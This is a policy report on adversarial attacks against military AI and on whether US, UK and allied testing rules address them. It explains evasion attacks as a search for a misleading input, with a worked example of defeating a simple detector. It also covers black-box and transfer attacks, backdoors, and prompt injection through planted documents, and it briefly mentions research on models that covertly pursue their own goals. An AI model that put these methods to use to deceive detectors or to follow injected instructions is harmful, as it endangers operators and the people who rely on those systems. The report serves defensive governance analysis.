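# Adversarial attacks on military AI: what defence governance requires, what it leaves out and why it trails the research

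## Attacks on machine learning and how a military system gets approved

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. An attacker might paint a vehicle so that an image model no longer labels it as one, or slip false examples into a model's training data. Early work dealt largely with spam filters. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy in March 2025 as voluntary guidance, to give the field a common vocabulary.

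A military system has an opponent from the start, often a state with its own laboratories, whereas a shop's recommendation engine may never face a determined attacker. Adequate assurance of a military system depends partly on research and partly on rules. A useful rule must name the attack, require a test for it, set a pass mark, and specify who decides when the system fails.

### Two invented systems

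Two examples will recur. Both are inventions, and neither describes a real programme.

The *vehicle detector* runs on a surveillance drone. In each frame of video, it draws a box around each object it classes as a vehicle and adds a label, such as "truck", with a confidence score. An analyst on the ground checks the result. A contractor built the detector from a neural network already trained on public photographs, then trained it further on labelled aerial pictures.

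The *intelligence assistant* is a commercial language model that a defence agency has connected to its archive of reports. When an analyst asks for a summary of the week's reporting on a port, software fetches the relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes the summary. The model can also call other software, for instance to search a second database or send a message.

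The US military has adopted real assistants like this one. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used the language model Claude during Operation Epic Fury, through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal in August 2026.

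### What a model learns, and why a patch does not fix it

A trained model is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. For the detector, the input *x* is a list of pixel values and the output is a set of scores for the possible labels. In between sit the model's parameters or weights, written θ, often many millions of them. Nobody sets these by hand. The developers collect *n* pictures *xᵢ* with their correct labels *yᵢ* and choose a loss *L*, a number that is large when the output is far from the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the average loss down:

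minimise over θ:  (1/n) Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

At each step the algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next piece of text. Developers then train them further on human-written answers and human ratings.

The resulting function works on new pictures to the extent that they resemble the old ones. The calculation does not account for pictures that an opponent has designed to mislead the model. Vassilev and colleagues mention one possible explanation for why such pictures can fool it: image models may rely on features that predict the label well in the training data but have little to do with how people recognise things.

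A programmer can fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the faulty line, which usually stops the old exploit and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A misreading by the vehicle detector comes from all the weights acting together, so there is no single line to correct. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may also be unable to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source code. The developers can retrain the model on correctly labelled pictures of attacks. This helps against similar attacks, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean pictures and gives no general assurance about the next attack. The widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can often supply, so the main evidence for most defences is that they have worked so far.

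Language models pose a further difficulty because they receive instructions and data as a single stretch of text. The taxonomy compares this to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing data separately from commands. Current language models offer no equally firm separation, though training and formatting can make a model less likely to confuse the two.

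Parts of the system can still be fixed. The agency could take away the assistant's ability to send messages, and no attack could get around that change through clever wording. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume a model will sometimes produce malicious output and limit what that output can do. The surrounding software also has ordinary bugs, which still need patches.

### Evasion as a search

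An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misreads it. Its usual formal statement reuses the pieces of the training problem:

maximise over δ:  L( f(x + δ; θ), y )  subject to  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

- *x* is the original input, here a picture of a truck, and *y* is its correct label.
- δ (delta) is the change the attacker adds, one number for each pixel.
- *f* is the model and θ its weights, which the attacker leaves alone.
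- *L* is the loss, so a high value means a badly wrong answer.
- ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change. With *p* = ∞ it is the largest change to any one pixel, with *p* = 2 the overall change (the square root of the summed squares), and with *p* = 0 the number of pixels altered.
- ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

Training searches for weights that lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures, while an evasion attack leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a picture that raises the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "civilian bus", instead searches for a picture that minimises the loss measured against that label.

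Small changes to an image can be enough to fool a detector because their effects can add up across many pixels. A detector far simpler than any in use might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight, add up the products, and report a vehicle when the total is above zero. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in size and a picture of a truck scores 1.5. If an attacker changes every pixel value by 0.02, or 2 per cent of its range, in whichever direction lowers the total, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −0.5, and the detector no longer reports the truck. Real networks are not simple sums, but small effects can accumulate across many inputs in them too.

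The budget ε is a conventional stand-in for "a person would not notice". A truck crew with paint and netting has no reason to stay within it, but they can alter only the truck's surface, and their pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Researchers model this by searching for a pattern that succeeds on average over many simulated views. A detector that resists every change within some small ε has therefore been tested against a narrower range of changes than it would face on a battlefield. The same problem arises with laboratory measurement.

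### The other attacks

The table follows the NIST taxonomy, with examples from the two invented systems.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker must reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a trained model misreads it | The scene or data that the model receives | A crew paints a truck and the detector draws no box |
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or with the model so that the finished model misbehaves | Training data, weights or training code | Someone plants mislabelled pictures in a public collection that the contractor uses |
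| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | The training data or model, and later the input | The detector ignores any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them | Documents, messages or web pages | A planted report leads the assistant to omit one unit's movements |
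| Jailbreak | Words a request so as to get round restrictions on a model's output | Access as a user | An insider obtains text that the developer had barred |
| Model extraction | Questions a model to learn its design or weights, or to build a working copy | Query access | An opponent builds a stand-in for the detector from its answers |
| Privacy attack | Recovers information about training data or confidential documents | Query access, sometimes the weights | An opponent learns that the training set included pictures of a particular base |

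Ordinary accuracy tests will usually reveal a poisoning attack that degrades the whole model, but they may miss one meant to cause errors on only a handful of inputs. Backdoors are even harder to find this way, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the test images. An outside supplier can also deliver a model that already contains a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that survive further training by the customer.

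NIST calls the injection attack in the table *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker is a third party who writes the text but never uses the system. The legitimate user often suffers the harm. In *direct* prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions. A jailbreak is an attack by the user aimed specifically at restrictions on output. The distinction matters for defence because checking who may log in gives some protection against direct injection but almost none against instructions in a document that arrives through normal collection.

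Among the privacy attacks, membership inference establishes whether a given record was in the training set, data reconstruction recovers the content of records, and property inference recovers facts about the set as a whole, such as the share of pictures taken in the desert. Any of these could expose what an intelligence agency collects. The taxonomy also classes model extraction as a privacy attack, though attackers often copy a model so that they can practise other attacks on it.

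### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access or alter. Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' knowledge into three levels. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. A *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of it, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its weights.

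A classified model can still be attacked, even though the strongest evasion attacks need the weights to calculate gradients. An attacker who can query the model can estimate from its answers alone how to change the input, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. An attacker without query access can build a substitute model and attack that, and the result often transfers to the original. The vehicle detector's contractor started from a public network, which an attacker could use to build a substitute, and an opponent who recovers a crashed drone may obtain the weights themselves. Testers assume white-box access, in which the attacker knows the weights, to measure the worst case. That includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

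### From requirement to use

Defence organisations call all the checking of a system test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In the United States, TEVV is part of a longer process. The Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, announced memorandums in November 2025 that changed who decides at several points in that process.

Approval begins with a requirement, a military service's statement of what it needs. Joint requirements used to pass through a long review process called JCIDS, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished. Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the forums that decide joint requirements and their funding. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, the analyst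 Mark Gunzinger calls the new process an improvement but worries that the Pentagon's policy officials may have no say in it.

A portfolio acquisition executive, who runs a group of related programmes, then decides with the programme manager what to buy, and a contracting officer signs the contract. The executive may give up some performance for earlier delivery within set thresholds, and takes larger trade-offs to a council that includes the operating forces. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs* lists the portfolios for July 2026, and the vehicle detector would probably belong to the intelligence and surveillance portfolio. The Pentagon prefers to buy software through a dedicated route that uses flexible agreements in place of traditional contracts, and would most likely buy the assistant that way.

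In developmental testing, engineers from the contractor and the government check the product against its specification, and the programme manager decides whether it is ready to proceed. The Department of War strategy puts portfolio executives in direct charge of both testing and contracting staff, so the official responsible for delivering on time also directs people whose findings could delay delivery. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation set testing policy. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that both revise their policies so that testers take part in planning a purchase.

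In operational testing, military users operate the system under realistic conditions. Each service has its own test organisation, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is outside the services, oversees selected programmes. The testers report their findings, and the acquisition official responsible for the programme decides whether to field the system.

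That outside check has shrunk. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, though it had recovered to 45 by September. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because of completed tests and cancellations. The office lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies and gained new units for cyber and space. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit behind these figures, identifies a risk that shortfalls will go undetected, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. According to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. Outsiders will therefore find such cases harder to spot.

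Authorisation to operate is a separate decision about security. A named authorising official reviews the evidence and either accepts the remaining risk and lets the system run, or refuses. The steps do not always follow the official order, because a test on a live network needs a temporary authorisation first. The Army wants authorisation to go faster. In October 2026 it opened Project Gatekeeper to speed up accreditation of vendors' software, and it plans to use frontier AI models in the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

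After deployment, commanders decide how their units use the system, and the programme manager decides when to update it. Monitoring should alert them both when the system behaves incorrectly. The authorising official can withdraw the authorisation.

The first document, the requirement, largely determines what is tested later. Suppose it requires the vehicle detector to find nine in ten military trucks by daylight from 3,000 metres. The contract repeats that figure. Developmental testers measure it on ordinary aerial pictures, and operational testers fly the drone over trucks whose crews have not tried to fool a neural network. The authorising official receives sound evidence about passwords, encryption and software flaws. Every official could do the job properly, and the detector would still reach its unit without anyone having tried an evasion attack on it.

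## What United States law and policy require

Nobody in that example broke a rule, unless some rule required an evasion test. The four marks of a useful rule, put as questions, help to establish whether one did:

1. Does the rule name the attack?
2. Does it require a test for that attack?
3. Does it set a pass mark?
4. Does it specify who decides what happens when the system fails?

If a rule requires "robust" systems but specifies no attack, the vehicle detector's contractor can test it in fog and rain and report that it is robust. The supplier of the intelligence assistant can satisfy a rule that mentions prompt injection but requires no test by writing a paragraph in a security plan. Suppose a team runs the test and one planted document in five makes the assistant leave something out. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants, is then 20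 per cent, but nobody has to act on it unless the rule sets a pass mark. The pass mark also has to state the attacker's access, because a detector that resists attackers without its weights may fail against someone who has them. If no rule says who decides what to do about the result, the decision will probably fall to the programme manager, who has a delivery date to meet.

American rules on military AI differ in how binding they are. Only Congress can remove a duty it has imposed by statute. A president's memorandum binds the agencies until that president or a later one replaces it. The secretary's directives and strategies bind the department, but the secretary can revise them. Toolkits and test guidance are mostly advisory, and they contain most of the detail on how to test.

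### The defence policy law

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act, many meant to speed up its adoption.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) comes closest to a rule about attacks. It gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to "develop and implement" a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address seven threats: prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, model tampering, data leakage, supply chain attacks and model serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model.

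That list fits the intelligence assistant much better than the vehicle detector. It omits evasion, although painting a truck is the most obvious way to attack the detector. Congress introduced the list with the word "including", so the Pentagon may add to it. The policy must also cover testing standards, to keep systems resilient against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", and a lawyer could argue that those words cover evasion. That reading seems strained, because a crew that paints its own truck hasn't manipulated anything that belongs to the Pentagon. The clause that calls for "industry-recognized frameworks" is more promising, because a policy that adopted NIST's taxonomy would cover evasion.

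The enacted text of section 1512 does not mention data poisoning by name either, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it among the section's risks. The section's references to model tampering and supply chain attacks probably cover most poisoning, and section 1513, on contractors' security, mentions it by name.

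Congress ordered testing standards but left their content to the Pentagon. It set no passing threshold in section 1512 and did not specify who decides what to do with a system that fails.

A web search found no trace of the policy. Congress also wanted a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the department secures its AI, including any gaps in protection against AI-specific threats. About three weeks before that date, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, described the report as still due. Its delivery is unconfirmed. The report goes to the House and Senate armed services committees, and section 1512 does not require anyone to publish it.

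U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, but the section does not name any attacks. The defence secretary must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

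The framework could still turn out to be demanding. The team must set assessment levels according to the risk of each use, so it could require an adaptive attack on a targeting aid but not on a travel-booking tool, although Congress has not obliged it to do so. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the section sets no substantive performance thresholds. They find this somewhat understandable, since figures in a statute can go out of date and are hard to change. They are more critical of undefined terms such as "governance structures", and of a timetable that allows two years for the first compulsory assessments while companies release new frontier models many times a year.

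Much also depends on whether a system counts as major. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and must support military activities or other departmental functions. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. The intelligence assistant would probably qualify, but the vehicle detector might not if only a few dozen analysts watch its video, even if their unit relies on it heavily. Basumallik and colleagues raise the same worry about powerful systems that few people can use, and find it unclear how far the framework governs systems that don't count as major.

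The framework must also let the Pentagon reuse assessments by other agencies. That saves work, but a civilian agency may have tested against an attacker with far less access than a hostile state could get.

Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), published six days before the bill became law, gives a more hopeful reading. Apollo, which tests AI models for misaligned behaviour, put sections 1512 and 1533 among the provisions with "high potential" to accelerate AI security. It also repeated its advice that the Pentagon define acceptable failure rates in its test plans before testing and compare the results with them. The advice concerned models that covertly pursue their own goals, but the same procedure would set a pass mark for tests of evasion attacks. Congress did not require the Pentagon to adopt it.

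Congress has protected some teams that could run such tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 stops the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a certification. Red teams play the opponent and try to make a system fail. The section covers teams that support operational testing.

### The sections on intelligence agencies

The same law has separate sections for the intelligence agencies. Section 6603 of the *FY2026 NDAA* requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer the director of national intelligence designates, to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must cover common uses such as object detection, so they would apply to the vehicle detector if an intelligence agency used it, but not if an artillery unit did, because the section covers only the intelligence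 community.

The standards must include benchmarks and methods for nine qualities, among them performance, safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Resistance to attack is not on the list, though an official could reasonably treat it as part of safety or trustworthiness. The section sets no deadline for the standards.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) is more clearly about an opponent. It directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries", which must identify vulnerabilities to theft or sabotage. Sabotage would presumably include poisoning a model or planting a backdoor. The NSA must share the guidance with the agencies, researchers and companies it thinks appropriate, but the section does not require any of them to run a test. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) also requires tracking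 how the agencies' AI systems perform, but this would probably miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It sets policy for AI across the military and intelligence agencies under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The Biden administration had issued the earlier memorandum in October 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

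Under the assurance heading, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. Taken literally, this second requirement would be the strictest rule on attacks in American policy. It might rule out the vehicle detector, because an opponent with the right paint may be able to degrade it. But the mention of contractual clauses suggests a narrower concern about suppliers who might switch a system off or change it. The Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in February.

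The definitions leave unclear whether robustness includes resistance to adversarial attacks. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", including outside the intended operating conditions, which could cover bad weather as well as enemy action. The phrase "adversarial attacks" occurs once, in the definition of "AI incident response", a term that appears nowhere else in the public text. The operative sections name only one attack on a model, "malicious distillation", which copies a model by training another on its outputs. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further.

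The memorandum requires testing in general terms. Agencies must apply "rigorous security and functionality measures", including TEVV. It left the details to later documents with two sets of deadlines.

By 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing:

- The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements.
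- Two White House officials had to produce a plan for computing resources, which should include an AI test range if money allows.

By 3 October, 120 days after the signing:

- The secretary of war, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard TEVV methods for national security AI.
- The same three officials had to develop a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, with "baseline AI security practices".

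The TEVV methods could matter more for the vehicle detector than anything else in the memorandum, because a required evasion test and pass mark would naturally belong in them. The methods go to two White House officials for review, and agencies will publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

The memorandum itself sets no standard for passing a security test. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties and privacy, but the memorandum assigns no one to decide what happens to a system that fails a test. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

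Federal policy as a whole has been moving towards protecting AI against attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as encoding human values, to guarding AI against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It was discussing an executive order that Trump signed three days before the memorandum.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

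The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers the development and fielding of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, and Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the update left its core unchanged.

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the clearest of the American instruments on who decides. Basumallik and colleagues describe two rounds of approval for autonomous weapons that need senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development. A second approval is needed before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. If there is an urgent military need, any of these officials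 can ask the deputy secretary to approve a waiver. Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, with the reasons and the expected duration. It does not require a second notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues would like Congress to close.

The 2023 text also calls for realistic testing to show that a weapon works against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A tester could reasonably read this as grounds for an evasion test if the weapon relies on an image model, but the wording is general and sets no acceptable failure rate. The vehicle detector and the intelligence assistant are not weapons, so the directive would apply to the detector only if someone built it into a weapon.

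The June memorandum ordered an updated directive by 3 September 2026 and annual reviews after that. Web and news searches found no report that the Pentagon had issued the update. According to Basumallik and colleagues, in July 2026 the House draft of the next NDAA gave the Pentagon a year to revise its policy, while the Senate draft prescribed the policy itself in much more detail.

The table gives the answers for the statutes, the presidential memorandum and the directive.

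| Instrument | Attack named | Test required | Pass mark | Who decides after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA section 1512 | Seven threats, including prompt injection and extraction, but not evasion | Policy must address standards for testing | None | Not specified |
| NDAA section 1533 | None | Assessment of major systems by 1 January 2028 | Left to the framework | Left to the framework |
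| NDAA section 6603 (intelligence agencies) | None | Standards for testing in proportion to risk | Left to the standards | Not specified |
| NDAA section 6601 (NSA guidance) | Theft and sabotage by states | None | None | Not specified |
| NSPM-11 | Malicious distillation | TEVV in general, with methods to follow | None | Not specified |
| Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | Countermeasures in general | Realistic testing against adaptive adversaries | None | Named senior officials approve the weapon or withhold approval |

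### The January strategy and the Responsible AI documents

The Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 9 January. It was one of three memorandums that, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), together set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the strategy launches seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and includes a 30-day requirement on keeping up with new models. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

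The strategy also has a Barrier Removal Board. The secretary can let the board waive the department's own instructions, which could include test guidance, but neither can waive a statutory duty under section 1512 or 1533. A programme office that wants a lasting reason to test for prompt injection would therefore do better to cite the statute than the department's guidance.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI documents include a set of ethical principles from 2020, a strategy from 2022 and a toolkit from 2023 that helps programme offices apply them. Two of the principles, reliability and governability, bear on attacks, at least indirectly. A reliable system performs its intended functions dependably, and a governable system can be disengaged or deactivated by people when it behaves in unintended ways. An opponent could defeat either property, but the principles contain no threat model or failure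 rate.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists the toolkit among the documents that acquisition staff could use as of November 2025. Its status since the January strategy is unclear. The status of the principles is somewhat more secure, because the assessment framework under section 1533 must cover compliance with ethical principles, which the Congressional Research Service interprets as the department's own. However, Lugo and Davis found no fixed point in the software buying process at which an official must check, before development begins, that human oversight works.

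### A study that rated the test guidance as explicit

Lugo and Davis also studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's preferred route for buying software, and gave its coverage of AI testing their highest rating. That rating is the best evidence that American test rules are not thin.

They invented two programmes and took both through the pathway's planning phase. One was an AI system that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights, included so that they could separate problems specific to AI from weaknesses in the pathway as a whole. For each programme they examined data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. They identified the documents a programme office would have to produce and searched the governing instructions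 and guidance for what those documents must contain.

They then rated the guidance on each matter as explicit, partial or absent. Explicit guidance contained "a direct mandate, role assignment, decision trigger, or specific content requirement". Partial guidance was relevant but not specific enough for offices to apply it consistently. For the targeting system, they rated the guidance on testing as explicit and the guidance on the other four matters as partial.

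The core instructions would not have earned a rating of explicit by themselves. They require a test strategy and continuous testing, but give little help with a model whose behaviour varies from one run or place to another. The chief digital and AI officer's organisation published supplementary guidance in 2024 that fills this gap. It gives direct instructions for planning a serious test, including suitable measures for AI and how to map the conditions in which a system performs acceptably. Lugo and Davis warn that an office that misses this guidance may fall back on test methods meant for deterministic software. The documents they reviewed range from mandatory instructions to advice, and a rating of explicit can depend on the advice.

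The rating covers variation in a model's behaviour and surroundings, not adversarial attacks. Lugo and Davis do not mention such attacks in their discussion of testing. The office buying the vehicle detector could follow everything they describe, measuring its accuracy in desert, in snow and at several altitudes, without ever testing it on a truck painted to fool the detector. The supplementary guidance may contain more about attacks than the study records, but the rating is not evidence either way.

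The method has limits, most of which Lugo and Davis acknowledge. One of the two, who has worked in defence acquisition, did all the rating, so there is no second set of ratings to compare. They examined written guidance for the planning phase but did not observe what testers did in any real programme. Their list of documents dates from November 2025, before the NDAA, the January strategy and the June memorandum.

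They do discuss attacks under cybersecurity, which they rated as partial. They found strong requirements for securing software and its supply chain throughout a system's life, but no clear requirement for a record linking each fielded release to the data, training settings and weights behind it. Without such a record, if the targeting system began to misidentify vehicles, the programme office might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a compromised model, a software exploit or an untrustworthy component from a supplier. It might also have trouble returning to an earlier version it knew was sound.

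## What the United Kingdom, NATO, the European Union and Australia require

A British programme office has a clearer duty to keep the kind of record that Lugo and Davis found missing from the American software pathway. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), teams must record the provenance of their data from collection until the AI takes it in, and control versions of all data that influences a model's output as carefully as versions of the model itself. If the vehicle detector began to misread trucks, its engineers could find out which pictures had trained the version in service and check them for poisoning.

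### The British directive

In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence described Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely. JSPs set internal policy for the ministry and the armed forces. They are closer in force to a Pentagon directive than to the NDAA, because the ministry can revise them without Parliament.

The directive clearly covers the vehicle detector. The examples in AGORA's plain-text copy of *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024) include software that detects and identifies objects for surveillance and reconnaissance. They also include decision-support tools, a category that probably covers the intelligence assistant. A supplier might call the assistant an office productivity tool, but the directive excludes such tools only where the material they produce carries low risk. Unlike section 1533,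 JSP 936 sets no minimum number of users, and it applies from the start of development.

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that teams are to apply as far as possible. Several clauses about attacks use "should".

| Matter | Teams must | Teams should |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse reasonable security threats, including misleading inputs and poisoned data | Include the supply chain and the development environment in the analysis |
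| Design | Tell the risk owner about remaining known vulnerabilities | Minimise the openings for adversarial attack |
| Opponents | Analyse security risks peculiar to AI | Include predictable behaviour in adversarial environments in risk analyses |
| Testing | Demonstrate performance in realistic edge cases, and safe behaviour outside the intended conditions | Provide evidence that the testing was sufficient |
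| Targets | Define performance targets and demonstrate that the system meets them | State how they will demonstrate each requirement |

JSP 936 identifies the attack relevant to the detector more clearly than section 1512 does. Security analyses must consider how an adversary could use a misleading input to cause an incorrect output, which describes an evasion attack. The same wording would cover an instruction planted in a report for the assistant. The analyses must also cover data poisoning and loss of privacy, but the security clauses do not mention backdoors or model extraction.

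A team could analyse an attack on paper without trying it, but another part of the directive comes close to requiring a trial. Teams must define the conditions in which a system is meant to work (its operational design domain) and demonstrate that it responds appropriately to inputs they can reasonably expect from outside that domain. The directive acknowledges that an adversary may push a defence system outside its domain. In a war, teams can reasonably expect crews to paint their trucks, so a reviewer would have good grounds to demand a demonstration with painted trucks.

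No clause in JSP 936 specifies how hard the testers have to try. They might paint three trucks in patterns of their own choosing, or use the detector's weights to compute the most effective pattern they can find. The second test would be much harder to pass, but either would satisfy JSP 936. The requirements are somewhat stricter for civilian robots and autonomous vehicles that the ministry buys for military use. Teams must identify how military conditions differ from those the product was designed for and test for any drop in performance, paying particular attention to hostile action.

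The ministry requires each team to set its own performance targets. These must suit the operating context, and teams must show that the system meets them, with greater confidence where failure would be more serious. The directive emphasises targets for reliability, a term it uses broadly enough to include security. On that reading, a team would have to write down the highest acceptable success rate for attacks. The American framework under section 1533 may eventually contain such thresholds, but it is not due until June 2027.

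A team could still choose a target that hides the problem. Where AI replaces people or older software, the directive suggests a standard called "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning the new system should perform at least as well overall as the old one. Suppose analysts working alone miss 10 per cent of trucks, while an AI detector misses 5 per cent of ordinary trucks but 80 per cent of those with a certain paint pattern. If one truck in twenty carries the pattern, the detector misses 8.75 per cent overall and still beats the analysts. An opponent would put the pattern on the trucks that matter most. A separate target for painted trucks would expose the weakness, and the directive does not prevent a team from setting one.

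JSP 936 sets out who decides more fully than most American rules do. Each use of AI must have a risk rating, which determines the level of approval it needs, and the riskiest uses can go to ministers even when their cost alone would not require it. If a fielded system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its operators must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Directive 3000.09 names the deciding officials more precisely, but it covers only weapons, while JSP 936 would also cover the detector and the assistant.

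A weakness of the rating is that it is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if controls are "in place and working as intended". For example, if a filter screens the assistant's documents for hidden instructions, a team that assumes the filter works may give the assistant a low rating, and the official who approves it may never learn how easily an attacker could get past the filter. An adaptive attack would test that assumption, but no clause requires one before the team sets the rating.

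The compulsory clauses are also less firm than the definition of "must" suggests. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. They may also tailor requirements that do not suit their use of AI, provided they assess and manage the added risk. A programme office without the means to run an evasion test could probably record the gap and proceed.

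The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. A brief search found no later version. Part 2, an ethical risk toolkit, contains more detailed guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a page of a training tool created with the ministry's research laboratory, states that Part 2 is not available to the general public. It might contain threat models and test methods that would settle some of these doubts.

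### The National Cyber Security Centre's attack classes

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, published a much fuller account of attacks in 2026. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* lists seven classes of attack: poisoning training data, training a model maliciously, manipulating a model's inputs, manipulating its artifacts (such as stored weights), attacking hardware, learning how a model works (characterisation) and recovering information about its training data (inversion). Input manipulation would cover the painted truck, which section 1512 leaves out, and presumably the planted report as well. NIST treats the two as separate attacks, so a British test report that uses only the term "input manipulation" may not tell an American reader what the testers did.

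The NCSC also matches the classes to eight goals an attacker might have, such as degrading performance or embedding hidden behaviour. This helps in writing a threat model because one class can serve several goals. Poisoning, for instance, can serve either of these goals, and each needs a different test.

The paper is advisory and sets no minimum standard, but it bears on the directive's requirement for "appropriate" safeguards. According to Digital Watch's summary, the NCSC considers ordinary security controls essential but finds that many weaknesses specific to machine learning need dedicated defences that are not yet mature or widely deployed. A programme office can therefore be required to protect a system when there is no reliable product it can buy to do so.

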